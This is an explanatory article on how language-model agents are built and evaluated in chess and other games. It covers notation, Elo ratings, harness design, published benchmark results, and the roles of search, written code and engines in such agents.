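# Evaluating language-model agents in chess and other sequential games

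## What are game agents, chess engines and Elo ratings?

A game agent is a language model together with the software that lets it observe a game and act in it. Researchers build game agents mainly to test language models. Games suit this purpose because they run over many moves, early choices limit later ones, and the result is clear. Researchers use chess most often. It has served as a test for artificial intelligence since the 1950s, and conventional chess programs, called engines, have long been stronger than any human, but they can only play chess. Language models also answer questions, translate and write software, so their play is evidence of how far a general ability with text extends to a task that has exact rules and requires planning.

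Agentification is turning a model that only produces text into a game agent. The harness is the software around the model that makes this possible: the prompts, any memory or tools, the code that extracts a move from the model's answer, and the rules for retrying after a bad one.

### A game as a series of decisions

In a sequential decision problem such as chess, an agent makes a series of choices, and each choice changes the situation it faces next.

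| Part | Meaning | In chess |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next | The pieces on their squares, the side to move, the remaining rights to special moves, and the history on which some draw rules depend |
| Observation | What the agent receives about the state | A diagram, a line of code for the position, or a list of the moves so far |
| Action | A choice open to the agent | A legal move |
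| Transition | The step from one state to the next | The piece moves, any captured piece leaves the board, and the opponent replies |
| Outcome | The result of the whole sequence | A win (1 point), a draw (½) or a loss (0) |
| Policy | The agent's rule for getting from an observation to an action | Whatever settles the player's choice of move |

A policy may involve chance, in which case it assigns each action a probability. The simplest example is the random player, a program that picks uniformly among the legal moves. White has 20 possible first moves, so the random player makes each with probability 1/20. The model and the harness together determine a game agent's policy, so the same model may choose different moves if the prompt or the retry rules change.

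Nothing on a chessboard is hidden, so the difference between state and observation is easy to overlook, but a harness can still leave out part of the state. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which language models play full games, shows the model a diagram without castling rights (whether king and rook may still make their joint move) and no earlier moves. The model therefore cannot know that its next move will repeat a position for the fifth time, which the harness scores as a draw.

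### Why a language model alone does not play

By default, a language model continues text. It takes the text so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), adds one token, and repeats. Further training makes it answer requests, but its output is still text. If the input is the opening of a chess game record, "1. e4 c5 2.", a likely continuation is "Nf3", which is a good move. The model may then continue with Black's reply and White's next move, until it has written a whole game without an opponent.

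This process does not keep track of the board, enforce the rules or wait for the opponent's move. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction in general terms between a passive model, which predicts, and an agent, which has some autonomy and acts on an environment. In chess, the harness has to supply the environment. It holds the true state of the game, shows the model some version of it, looks for a move in the answer, and applies that move only if it is legal.

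Game agents can struggle to make legal moves. Kolasani and colleagues reproduce an error message rejecting the move d5e4, which would have moved a black pawn diagonally to an empty square. Pawns move diagonally only to capture. The answer had the right format and named a piece that was on d5, so only a program that tracked the position could catch the mistake. An agent that keeps making such errors may lose by forfeit, which means losing because of an illegal move, an unreadable answer or a timeout rather than through play.

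### Writing down positions and moves

Since a language model works with text, the harness must put the game into text. Here is one position as a plain board, with capital letters for White's pieces, small letters for Black's and dots for empty squares:

```
8  rnbqkbnr
7  pp.ppppp
6  ........
5  ..p.....
4  ....P...
3  .....N..
2  PPPP.PPP
1  RNBQKB.R
   abcdefgh
```

White has advanced the king's pawn two squares and brought out a knight (N, because K stands for the king). Black has advanced one pawn. FEN, a one-line text code for a complete chess position, puts the same situation like this:

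```
rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2
```

This example and its rules come from the *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), a standard that readers of the internet newsgroup rec.games.chess drew up. The first of the six fields lists the pieces rank by rank, from the eighth to the first, with digits for runs of empty squares. The "b" means that Black is to move, and "KQkq" means that both sides may still be able to castle on either wing. The dash fills the field for en passant, a pawn capture that is possible only directly after an opposing pawn's double step. The last two numbers give the plies (moves by one side) since the latest capture or pawn move and the number of the current full move.

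PGN, the standard text record of a chess game, gets to the same position by way of its history. A full PGN file opens with labelled lines for the event, the date, the players and so on, and then lists the moves:

```
1. e4 c5 2. Nf3 *
```

The asterisk marks an unfinished game. FEN shows where each piece stands but not how it got there. PGN gives the whole history, but the reader has to play through it to find the pieces, which takes a fair amount of bookkeeping after forty moves.

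PGN records moves in standard algebraic notation, which gives the piece and its destination, so Nf3 means a knight moves to f3. Engines communicate with other software through the UCI protocol, which gives the start and end squares, so the same move from g1 is g1f3. Kingside castling is O-O in algebraic notation and, for White, e1g1 in UCI.

The choice of notation affects how hard it is to write a legal move correctly. Algebraic notation adds an extra letter when two pieces of the same kind could go to the same square. In an example from rec.games.chess, White has knights on c3 and g1 that can both reach e2, so the moves are Nce2 and Nge2. If a black bishop pins the c3 knight to White's king, only the g1 knight can legally move to e2, and the correct form is Ne2. A player who writes Nge2 has chosen a legal move but written it incorrectly. Some programs accept this and others reject it. UCI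 avoids the problem because the move is written g1e2 in both cases.

### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine chooses a move by looking ahead. The developers of Stockfish, a free engine far stronger than any human, begin their explanation with a method called minimax. The program goes through its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on to a set depth in plies. It gives every final position a number and works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. Suppose move A lets the opponent choose between positions worth +50 and −200 to the engine, and move B between +10 and +30. Then A is worth −200 and B is worth +10, so the engine plays B. It searches to depth 1 first, then 2, then 3, as far as time allows. Finding a checkmate in five moves takes depth 9, because it involves five moves by the engine and four replies. The number of positions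 grows so fast that a complete search gets no further than a depth of perhaps 8 to 10, even at millions of positions per second. Engines therefore drop unpromising lines early and follow forcing ones, such as checks, further. At high depths, Stockfish 15.1 considered on average only about 1.5 moves per ply. Because it skips so many moves, it sometimes overlooks a short checkmate that plain minimax would find.

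An evaluation function assigns the number to each final position. A simple one adds up the values of the pieces and adjusts for factors such as king safety. Stockfish 19, the 2026 release, uses a neural network that its developers trained on hundreds of billions of positions. Engines give the result in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 traditionally meant an advantage worth one extra pawn. Stockfish's developers have since rescaled its evaluation so that +100 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine and 0 means a nearly certain draw. They fitted this scale to games that Stockfish played against itself, and it does not apply to weak players, who can easily lose from +100. Meyer-Kahlen's *UCI (=universal chess interface)* includes a sample session in which an engine examines the position after 1. e4 e5. The engine outputs +13 centipawns at depth 1, after examining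 13 positions, and +20 at depth 3, after 423. When it receives the command to stop, it returns g1f3 as its best move.

### What an Elo rating predicts

A centipawn score describes a position. An Elo rating describes a player, and it does so by predicting results against other players. If a player has rating R and the opponent has rating R_opp, the player's expected score is

```
E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opp − R) / 400))
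```

where E is the average number of points per game, with a draw as half a point. Take a player rated 200 points above the opponent. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, ten to that power is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 0.76.

| Rating gap | Expected score, stronger player | Expected score, weaker player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

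The International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), uses a table that matches these values to two decimals, except at 400 points, where it gives 0.92. Each additional 400-point gap in rating multiplies the ratio of the two expected scores by ten, so at a gap of 800 the weaker player can expect about one point in a hundred games.

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the chance of winning. A score of 0.64 could come from 64 wins and 36 losses, or from 28 wins and 72 draws. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, a study in which AI coding agents wrote chess engines, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) explain a 100-point lead as winning roughly two games in three. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it is slightly too high and ignores draws.

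The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating leaves the predictions unchanged. FIDE's regulations accordingly describe the scale as arbitrary, and ratings can fall below zero. Kolasani and colleagues, for example, put the random player at −122. To turn differences into actual ratings, someone has to fix the rating of at least one player, the anchor opponent. Running the formula in reverse then gives an estimate of an unknown player's rating from its results. That rating is relative to a rating pool, the set of players whose games against each other define the scale. Acher and Jézéquel warn that a rating of 1800 among engines is not directly equivalent to 1800 among FIDE's human players, although the units are the same.

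### Why researchers use chess, and what it leaves out

The rules of chess are fixed and complete, so a short program can decide whether a move is legal and whether a game is over, without anyone having to judge quality as they would with an essay. Engines add a second check by scoring each move as well as the final result.

Chess also offers opponents at every level. Under the Elo formula, a player's results show little about its strength if it wins or loses every game. Testers can start with the random player, move on to engines weakened to a chosen strength, and finish with engines that no human can beat. Few other tests are so easy to make harder as models improve.

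Chess.com, a playing site with more than 200 million members, publishes its players' ratings. In late 2025, Kolasani and colleagues took from it an average rating of 611 and a top rating of 2839, held by Magnus Carlsen. A rating on this scale shows lay readers where a language model stands among human players, which makes it easier to understand than most benchmark scores. The comparison is only as good as the link between the scale and the opponents the model faced.

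Chess has limits as a test. Both players see the whole board, so an agent doesn't have to guess at hidden cards or bluff, as it would in poker. There are only two players, and what one gains the other loses, so an agent never has to form an alliance, bargain or decide whom to trust, and a high chess rating is poor evidence that it could.

Published games make a language model's score harder to interpret, even as a measure of chess ability alone. People have published games for centuries, and by 1994 a CD-ROM listed on rec.games.chess held more than 300,000 of them. Language models learn from very large collections of text, and some developers train them on published games, so a model may play a good move from memory rather than by working out the position. Kolasani and colleagues argue that full games resist memorisation because there are so many possible positions. That argument is sound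 for the middle of a game against an unpredictable opponent, but much weaker for the first few moves, where a model can follow well-known openings such as 1. e4 c5 2. Nf3 without calculating anything.

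## How is a language model turned into a game player?

A harness turns a language model into a player by calling it at least once for every ply the model has to make and doing all the other work itself. In the simplest game agents, the model chooses every move. Other agents leave part of the choice to search, code or an engine, so their scores have to be interpreted differently. For example, *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) breaks one planning agent into its components and reports that a planning layer added 24 percentage points to the win rate without calling the model.

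### The agent loop

The work for one ply falls into eight steps, and nearly all of them involve a choice by whoever builds the harness.

| Step | What the harness does | What the builder decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encode the state | Puts the true position into a form the model can read | Text or image; diagram, FEN or move list |
| 2. Build the prompt | Adds instructions to the position | Whether to include past moves, legal moves or advice |
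| 3. Call the model | Sends the prompt and waits for text | Model settings and time limit |
| 4. Parse the answer | Looks for a move in the text | How strict to be about format |
| 5. Check legality | Tests the move against the rules | What to do with ambiguous notation |
| 6. Retry or forfeit | Sends an error message and calls again, or ends the game | Number of attempts; how much the message reveals |
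| 7. Update the state | Applies the move and gets the opponent's reply | Very little |
| 8. Carry memory forward | Keeps something from this ply for the next | Everything, a summary, notes or nothing |

Steps 4 and 5 catch different mistakes. "I would bring out a knight" contains no move, so parsing fails. "Nf3" parses, but it is illegal if one of White's own pieces already stands on f3. Kolasani and colleagues count the two kinds separately, and unparseable answers made up 62% of the errors in their benchmark. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts both kinds as illegal moves. Its parser, from the python-chess library, accepts algebraic notation, start and end squares, and hybrids such as g4xg7, but rejects ambiguous moves. A stricter parser would count some of the same answers as errors, making the same model look like a worse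 player.

### Three ways to ask for a move

The simplest method is to let the model complete a game record. The harness sends the PGN so far, takes the first move from the continuation and discards the rest. This needs no instructions and suits a model trained on many game records, but the harness never gives the model a board. Kolasani and colleagues are wary of earlier claims that language models play surprisingly good chess, because many of those claims rely on such completions, on idealised prompts or on only a few models.

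A harness can instead put everything into a single prompt and ask for an answer. In the study of generalization and memorization, the prompt contains a FEN and requests the strongest move in both algebraic and UCI notation, with a short justification, all in JSON (a standard format with labelled fields). Every model gets the same wording. The chess example in *AutoHarness* (2026), a study of harness code that a model writes itself, uses a text diagram, and its original version also lists the valid moves. A model can avoid illegal moves by copying from that list, but the study also has a version without it, where the model has to apply the rules itself. One of the study's prompts asks the model to weigh the most promising moves first and then put its choice between two markers so the parser can find it.

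The third method is a dialogue with tools, which are functions the model can call by writing their names. The model decides what to look at before it moves. It must pick a sensible action and write it in the right form, which adds a difficulty that has little to do with chess. Kolasani and colleagues chose this method because they wanted to measure both how well models play and how well they follow instructions.

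### One ply in LLM Chess

In LLM Chess the model normally plays Black. When White has moved, the harness opens a fresh conversation, tells the model that it is a professional chess player with the black pieces, and offers three actions:

- `get_current_board` returns a diagram of the position made of chess symbols.
- `get_legal_moves` returns the legal moves in UCI notation.
- `make_move`, followed by a move such as e7e5, plays that move and ends the ply.

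Kolasani and colleagues print a sample from the start of a game. The model first writes `get_current_board` and gets the diagram. It then writes `get_legal_moves` and gets a list that includes e7e5. In its third message it writes `make_move e7e5`, and the harness applies the move, confirms it and passes play to White. At three calls per move, a game that runs to the limit of 100 moves takes 300 calls to the model. A model may also skip both requests and move at once, but it then moves without seeing the position, because the opening message doesn't show it.

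The model has ten turns to make a move, and it loses if it uses them all asking for the board and the legal moves. At each turn, it has three attempts to produce a valid action. If the harness can't parse an answer, it sends a reminder of the three actions and their format. If a move is illegal, the harness sends an error message, such as one from the benchmark that begins "Failed to make move: illegal uci: 'b6c5'" and then gives the FEN of the position.

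In that FEN, the group for the sixth rank is `1N2n1P1`, so the piece on b6 is a white knight. Black was trying to move an opponent's piece, and in a direction knights can't move. The model can try again, but a third bad answer in a row on the same turn loses the game.

After an illegal move, the harness sends the model the position in FEN, whatever board format the rest of the conversation uses. The FEN includes castling rights, which the ordinary diagram omits, so the model receives information that one with no illegal moves may lack. This makes comparisons between formats slightly less reliable.

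### What the model remembers

LLM Chess starts a new conversation for each ply, without the earlier moves or the model's earlier thoughts. Kolasani and colleagues chose this design partly because engines can find a good move from the position alone, and they wanted to hold language models to the same standard. The other reason was that in early trials, including the move history made the prompt longer, and some models became worse at following the instructions.

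*A Harness for LLM Chess*, a hobbyist's post on the playing site Lichess, describes the opposite choice. Each player has a private conversation that lasts the whole game, so a plan made on move 8 for a kingside attack is still in the conversation on move 12. The hobbyist thinks this makes play more purposeful, which is plausible, but the post doesn't compare play with and without the memory.

A model can take in only so much text at once, so even a harness that tries to keep the full history may have to drop some of it. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tested what happens when a harness drops the oldest turns. The agent saw a fact early in a long task and needed it near the end to choose among ten options. In half of the tasks it could look the fact up again. With the full history, OpenAI's low-cost model gpt-6-luna succeeded in all 200 tasks of each kind. With a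 shortened history, it still succeeded in all 200 tasks that allowed lookup, but in only 15 of the 200 that did not, which is roughly what guessing would achieve. In the tasks without lookup, a small model from Anthropic, claude-haiku-5-5, fell from 200 successes to 0 because it gave no answer when the fact was missing from its history.

This result helps to identify what information a chess harness can discard between moves. If the harness shows the model the board at every ply, it doesn't need to keep a separate record of where the pieces are. The model's plan is not on the board, so it is lost unless the harness carries it forward.

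A reasoning model is trained to write out extended working before it answers, and it may discover something there that never appears in its visible reply. If the harness sends back only the replies, the model loses that discovery on later turns. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models have to discover things by playing games, therefore returns the working to the model each turn wherever the provider allows it.

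### Which parts of a harness help?

*General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness whose parts can be switched on and off. Its perception module converts the screen into text. For grid games, it can take the layout from the game's software and list objects with their coordinates, such as "Box at (2,3)". The memory module stores recent states and moves and has the model comment briefly on whether its last move worked. A reasoning module combines this information, and the model chooses an action.

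Thirteen models from 2024 and 2025 played four puzzle games, with three runs per game for each model except the expensive o1 and o3, which had one. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level impossible. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles together to make larger ones. The other two games were Tetris and Candy Crush, in which the player swaps sweets to line up matching ones. Ten of the models played both with and without the harness, and on average they did better with it in all four games. The gain was about two boxes in Sokoban and 218 sweets over 50 moves in Candy Crush. All four gains were statistically significant, though the one in Tetris only barely (p = 0.049).

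The harness reduced the number of model-game pairings that scored below random play from 13 of 30 to one. These counts exclude Sokoban, where random play always scores zero.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the modules separately on six models. These are the averages across the six:

| Game | Neither module | Memory only | Perception only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (boxes on targets) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
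| Tetris (pieces plus lines) | 13.2 | 13.8 | 20.1 | 17.3 |
| 2048 (logarithmic score) | 84.2 | 108.0 | 93.8 | 112.0 |
| Candy Crush (sweets removed) | 87.1 | 129.4 | 148.0 | 294.9 |

(One Tetris entry, 106.7 for GPT-4o with both modules, is evidently a misprint. The average uses 14.0, the figure that Zhang and colleagues give elsewhere.)

In Sokoban and Tetris, where the exact arrangement of the board matters most, the gain came mainly from help with perception, partly because the model no longer had to read a picture. The three models without a baseline score accept only text, which suggests that models playing without the harness had to work from the screen. A chess harness that sends the position as FEN text already provides this kind of help.

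Memory mattered more in 2048, but mainly for weaker models. Llama 4 Maverick rose from 44.6 to 98.1 with memory alone. Every ten points on this scale represent a doubling in the total value of merged tiles, so Llama's total rose about fortyfold. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which started at 120.5, gained nothing. The likely reason is that a game ended after ten turns in a row without any change to the board, and models without extended reasoning tended to repeat moves that did nothing. A random player rarely gets stuck this way, and it scored 100.4, far above Llama without memory. The memory module may therefore have helped Llama mainly by stopping it from repeating useless moves, with little improvement in strategy.

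In Candy Crush, the perception module alone did slightly better on average than the memory module alone, but with three runs per model and a standard deviation as high as 240 sweets, this difference could easily be chance. The large gain appeared only with both modules. These results don't really support Zhang and colleagues' description of Candy Crush as a game where memory is crucial.

The prompt's wording may also affect scores. With two reasonable, hand-written prompts for 2048, o4-mini averaged raw scores of 4,432 and 3,680. Runs again varied by about a thousand points, so the gap is suggestive at best. An automatic procedure for improving prompts narrowed the gap to 469 points.

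#### Longer games

Puzzles on a small grid are a narrow sample. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Orak*, connected 12 models to 12 video games, from the fighting game *Street Fighter III* to the farming game *Stardew Valley*. They compared four ways of running each turn. The model could act directly, comment on its last action first (reflection), set itself a subtask first (planning), or do both before acting. GPT-4o's scores, as percentages of the maximum, show how much the best choice depends on the game:

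| Game | Act directly | Reflection | Planning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stardew Valley* (earn money from crops) | 40.5 | 18.3 | 64.6 | 95.7 |
| *StarCraft II* (build an army and win a war) | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| *Minecraft* (craft a given item) | 0.0 | 50.0 | 13.0 | 50.0 |
| *Ace Attorney* (find contradictions in testimony) | 49.9 | 85.3 | 52.7 | 52.8 |
| *Her Story* (search an archive of interviews) | 64.0 | 61.3 | 59.2 | 61.8 |
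| *Street Fighter III* (win fights) | 29.7 | 23.3 | 30.0 | 23.3 |

The combination helped most where early preparation brings benefits much later, as in farming and building an army, but it did not help with fighting. In *Ace Attorney*, adding a planning step to reflection removed nearly all of the benefit of reflection. Some of these differences rest on very few games. The spread of the *StarCraft II* results is consistent with two wins out of four for acting directly, which would mean the perfect score reflects only two more wins.

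The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B gained little from these extra steps. It scored zero in five of the 12 games whatever the method, and its best average rank came from reflection alone. Park and colleagues suggest that the steps make the prompt too complex for a small model. The *Orak* ranking also gives GPT-4o and o3-mini an advantage, because for each game the default method for all 12 models was the one that worked best for those two.

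*Orak* also compares text and image input directly. In *Stardew Valley*, GPT-4o scored 95.7 from a text description, 0 from the screen alone and 49.2 from both together. Claude 3.7's score fell from 63.0 to 0 without text. But adding images to the text doubled Claude's score in *Street Fighter III* from 16.7 to 33.3, perhaps because a fight is hard to describe in words. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may read screens better.

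In tests from 2026, the most useful part of the harness varied with the task. *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026) removed modules one at a time from an agent for text-based worlds. In ALFWorld, where the agent does household chores, success fell most, by 16 to 18 percentage points, without its record of what it had explored and done. In BabyAI, where it finds its way around a grid, success fell most without predictions of what each action would do, from 64% to 37%. *AgenticSTS* (2026) tested an agent in the card game *Slay the Spire*, but with too few games to establish whether written advice helped. The agent won three and four games in two sets of ten without extra help, and six out of ten in each of three versions where the harness supplied advice at suitable moments. Even with all the games pooled, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 15% of the time.

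### Why a score belongs to the model and the harness together

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, publishes results from two harnesses. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

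In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness at its maximum reasoning effort. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, and 96.7% there with reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. News reports, including TNW's own, had compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which was measured in the Standard harness. That harness had also lowered Sol's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement in Sol's score to retained reasoning and condensed history.

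Mixing harnesses can even reverse a ranking. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2% in the Standard harness, the highest score there, although it comes from a checkpoint earlier than the released model. Someone who set this beside GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% would conclude that Astra was 18.7 points better. The difference splits into two parts:

```
99.9 − 81.2  =  (99.9 − 62.7)  +  (62.7 − 81.2)
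    18.7     =      37.2       +     (−18.5)
```

The first part compares Astra across two harnesses. The second compares the two models in the same harness, where Astra performs worse.

Lencevicius tried to find out which component causes such gaps, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games. The average score was 9 when the harness dropped old turns and invited the model to take notes. It rose to 63 when the harness summarised old turns instead, fell to 36 when the invitation to take notes was removed, and reached 72 when the harness returned the model's reasoning, still without the invitation. The overall gap is large, but how much each component contributes is uncertain, because each figure rests on one run per game, two runs of the same game in the same harness differed by 40 points, and Lencevicius had picked games with a large known gap.

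Harnesses do not always matter this much. In programming, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a rise from 45.9% to 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 on one benchmark after a change of harness. But *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three programming harnesses across seven models and found no consistent winner, with most differences on its larger set of tasks within five points. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how far different harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models, and found that agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. A programming agent can usually reopen a file it has forgotten, whereas a player in ARC-AGI-3 may lose a rule that took fifty moves to discover. That would explain much of the difference between programming and games, though no one has tested it across the two fields.

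One response is to use the same plain harness for every model. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, keeps results from harnesses built for its games off the official leaderboard and lists them on a separate one. Using a shared harness makes the comparison between models fairer, but the ranking holds only for that harness, and a model may have abilities that it would show only in a different one. The line between harness and model can also move. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers wrapped around GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends that anyone who wants to judge the model itself test it in several harnesses and report how much the conclusions change.

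## When search, code or an engine is added, what is being tested?

A game agent may become much stronger when search, code or an engine helps choose its moves, even if the language model has not improved.

In *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making*, a talk about research at Google DeepMind, Murphy (2026) distinguishes three uses for code that a model writes. Code as harness checks the model's moves. Code as world model computes the result of each move so that a search program can plan. Code as policy chooses the moves. During the game, the model decides less in the second use than in the first, and least in the third.

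### Code that checks the model's moves

The smallest of these additions blocks illegal moves. In Murphy's figures, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, made legal chess moves 84% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would make ten legal moves in a row in about 17% of games. *AutoHarness* attributes 78% of the model's losses in a 2025 chess competition to illegal moves.

In *AutoHarness*, Flash writes the code that checks its own moves. A training program runs a draft of this code in ten copies of a game, for up to 1,000 steps, and stops when the code makes an illegal move or crashes. It sends up to five failures back to the model, which revises the draft. The program keeps every draft and chooses the next one to revise by Thompson sampling, which picks each draft with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. Chess took 64 rounds of revision, compared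 with an average of 14.5. In new tests on 145 games, the finished code produced only legal moves.

During play, the model proposes a move and the code checks it. If the move is illegal, the harness prompts the model again with a warning. Across 16 two-player games, Flash with this code won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. Against Flash without the code, it won 64.8%. The second comparison isolates the effect of the code, because the model is the same on both sides. It doesn't show that Flash became a better strategist, because an illegal move loses a two-player game at once, and a player that never makes one also wins whenever its opponent does.

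### Search guided by a model

A search program can take over more of the choice and use the model's output to guide its search. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree, favouring those that have done well so far, looked good at the outset, or rarely been tried. When it reaches a new position, it adds it to the tree, estimates its value, and uses the estimate to update every position along the path. After a set number of simulations, the program plays the move that has come out best.

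In the basic version, all moves look equally good at the outset, and the value of a new position comes from playing random moves to the end of the game. Schultz and colleagues replaced both with a model of 2.7 billion parameters. In one call, the model writes out the legal moves and an estimated chance of winning after each. The probability with which the search first considers a move *a* is

```
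P(a) = (1 − ε) · G(a) + ε / L
```

where G(a) favours the moves with the highest estimates and is zero outside the top few, L is the number of legal moves, and ε is a small number. If ε were 0.1 in a position with 30 legal moves, even a move that the model ranked last would keep a probability of about 0.3%, so the search could still discover that the model was wrong. The model also writes out the position that follows each move, so the search needs no separate program for the rules.

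| Chess player | Simulations per move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|
| Basic search, no model | 100 | 805 |
| Model, no search | none | 2923 |
| Model with search | 100 | 2988 |
| Model with search | 500 | 3131 |
| Model with search | 2,000 | 3209 |

Most of the strength in chess came from the model. Search added 65 points with 100 simulations and 286 with 2,000. Search mattered more in Connect Four. On a scale that puts the basic search at 0, the model alone reached only 98, while the model and search together reached 342 with 100 simulations. The chess ratings are rough because their scale comes from Stockfish's ratings in fast games, and Schultz and colleagues note that their searching agents would be too slow to play at that speed.

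They call this external search, because a separate program runs it. For internal search, they trained the model to write out the whole search in a single answer. They built trees of moves and replies, used Stockfish to evaluate the positions, and turned each tree into text, finishing one branch before starting the next. With the numbers from the earlier minimax example, a simplified tree would look like this:

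```
move A
  reply 1: +50
  reply 2: −200
  value of A: −200
move B
  reply 1: +10
  reply 2: +30
  value of B: +10
best move: B
```

The prompt sets how many moves the model considers at each point and how far ahead it looks, and the model chooses its move without an outside program. On 5,980 test positions, it produced a search tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and it played better when the prompt asked for a larger tree. In one example, it first preferred a move to d6, but after looking one step further along its three best moves, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

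Neither result is about a general-purpose model. Schultz and colleagues trained theirs only on game data, and it can't hold a conversation. The same is true of an earlier chess agent by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move. They then trained a transformer, the type of network that language models use, with 270 million parameters to predict the 15 billion evaluations. To play, the agent scores each legal move with this network and plays the one with the highest score, without looking ahead.

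On Lichess, this specialist reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans and 2299 against other programs. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model from 2023, reached 1755 against programs. Since a fairly small transformer can learn to play this well, the architecture alone does not explain why general models play chess poorly, and their training is a more likely reason.

Even the specialist gets some help from an engine during play. In easily won positions, the specialist tended to play aimlessly because many moves looked equally good. So when its five best moves all have an estimated winning chance above 99%, Stockfish confirms this and chooses among them.

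### Search over rules that a model wrote

In the next type of agent, the general-purpose model is used only before the game begins. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in ordinary language and records of five games, and the model wrote a Python program that simulates the game. According to *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), such a program must be able to apply an action, list the legal actions, identify whose turn it is, give the rewards at the end, and produce what each player observes. These functions cover every part of a sequential decision problem except the policy.

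The five records also serve as tests. For each recorded move, the program must correctly predict the next position, the reward and the legal moves. When a test fails, the model gets the error message and tries again, until all tests pass or it runs out of calls. Monte Carlo tree search then uses the program to play the game, running 1,000 simulations before each move.

Lehrach and colleagues compared this agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly, so the same model wrote the rules that one player used and chose the other player's moves. The agent with search did at least as well in nine of ten games, four of which were new and could not have been in the model's training data. It did better in all five games without hidden information, including a new variant of chess.

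The same search was also run with the games' true code, and in the five games without hidden information, neither version was clearly better. The rules the model wrote therefore worked as well for the search as the real ones. The agent's results are good evidence that Gemini can translate rules into code, but they are little evidence of whether it can plan in a game, because the search did the planning.

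A win can be misleading. In the card game gin rummy, the agent beat Gemini even though the program still predicted fewer than 80% of test transitions correctly after 500 calls. Lehrach and colleagues attribute the win to Gemini's weakness at the game, including its frequent forfeits.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) concludes that a program's accuracy on randomly played games does not guarantee that it is good enough for actual play. Random games rarely reach the situations where an unusual rule matters. For instance, a chess program without en passant would pass nearly every test from random games, but its search would overlook the capture in a serious game.

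### Programs that play without the model

Code as policy also removes the search, unless the model includes one in its program. In a second experiment in *AutoHarness*, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote complete players for 16 one-player games, using the reward as well as the legality of moves to guide its revisions. The programs averaged 0.870 out of 1, against 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, which chose each move itself. GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the programs in three, with eight ties, so the averages exaggerate the programs' advantage. Each program had also been through about 89 rounds of revision on its game before the comparison. Running the programs cost almost nothing, while the GPT-5.2 tests cost roughly $640.

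The experiment left out two-player games, where a good player usually has to search through the opponent's replies. A chess engine does this search, and coding agents can now write one. In early 2026, Acher and Jézéquel asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for chess engines without explaining how engines work. The agents produced 34, including 29 written from scratch in 17 programming languages, one of which was LaTeX, normally used to typeset documents.

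The agents tested their own work, partly by counting all possible sequences of moves to a given depth and comparing the total with published values. From the starting position, there are 20 sequences of one ply and 400 of two. The agents were much worse at measuring playing strength. They overrated their engines by 200 to 1,100 points because they ran too few games and played them too fast. Acher and Jézéquel therefore had all the engines play the same outside opponents.

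The strongest engines, all written in mainstream compiled languages, reached ratings of about 1900 to 2100. Engines in other kinds of language were hundreds or even thousands of points weaker. The same coding agents wrote all of them, so an engine's rating is a poor measure of how much chess the agent knows. The rating also depends on how well the agent handles the programming language and on how many positions the finished program, which plays without the language model, can examine in the time available.

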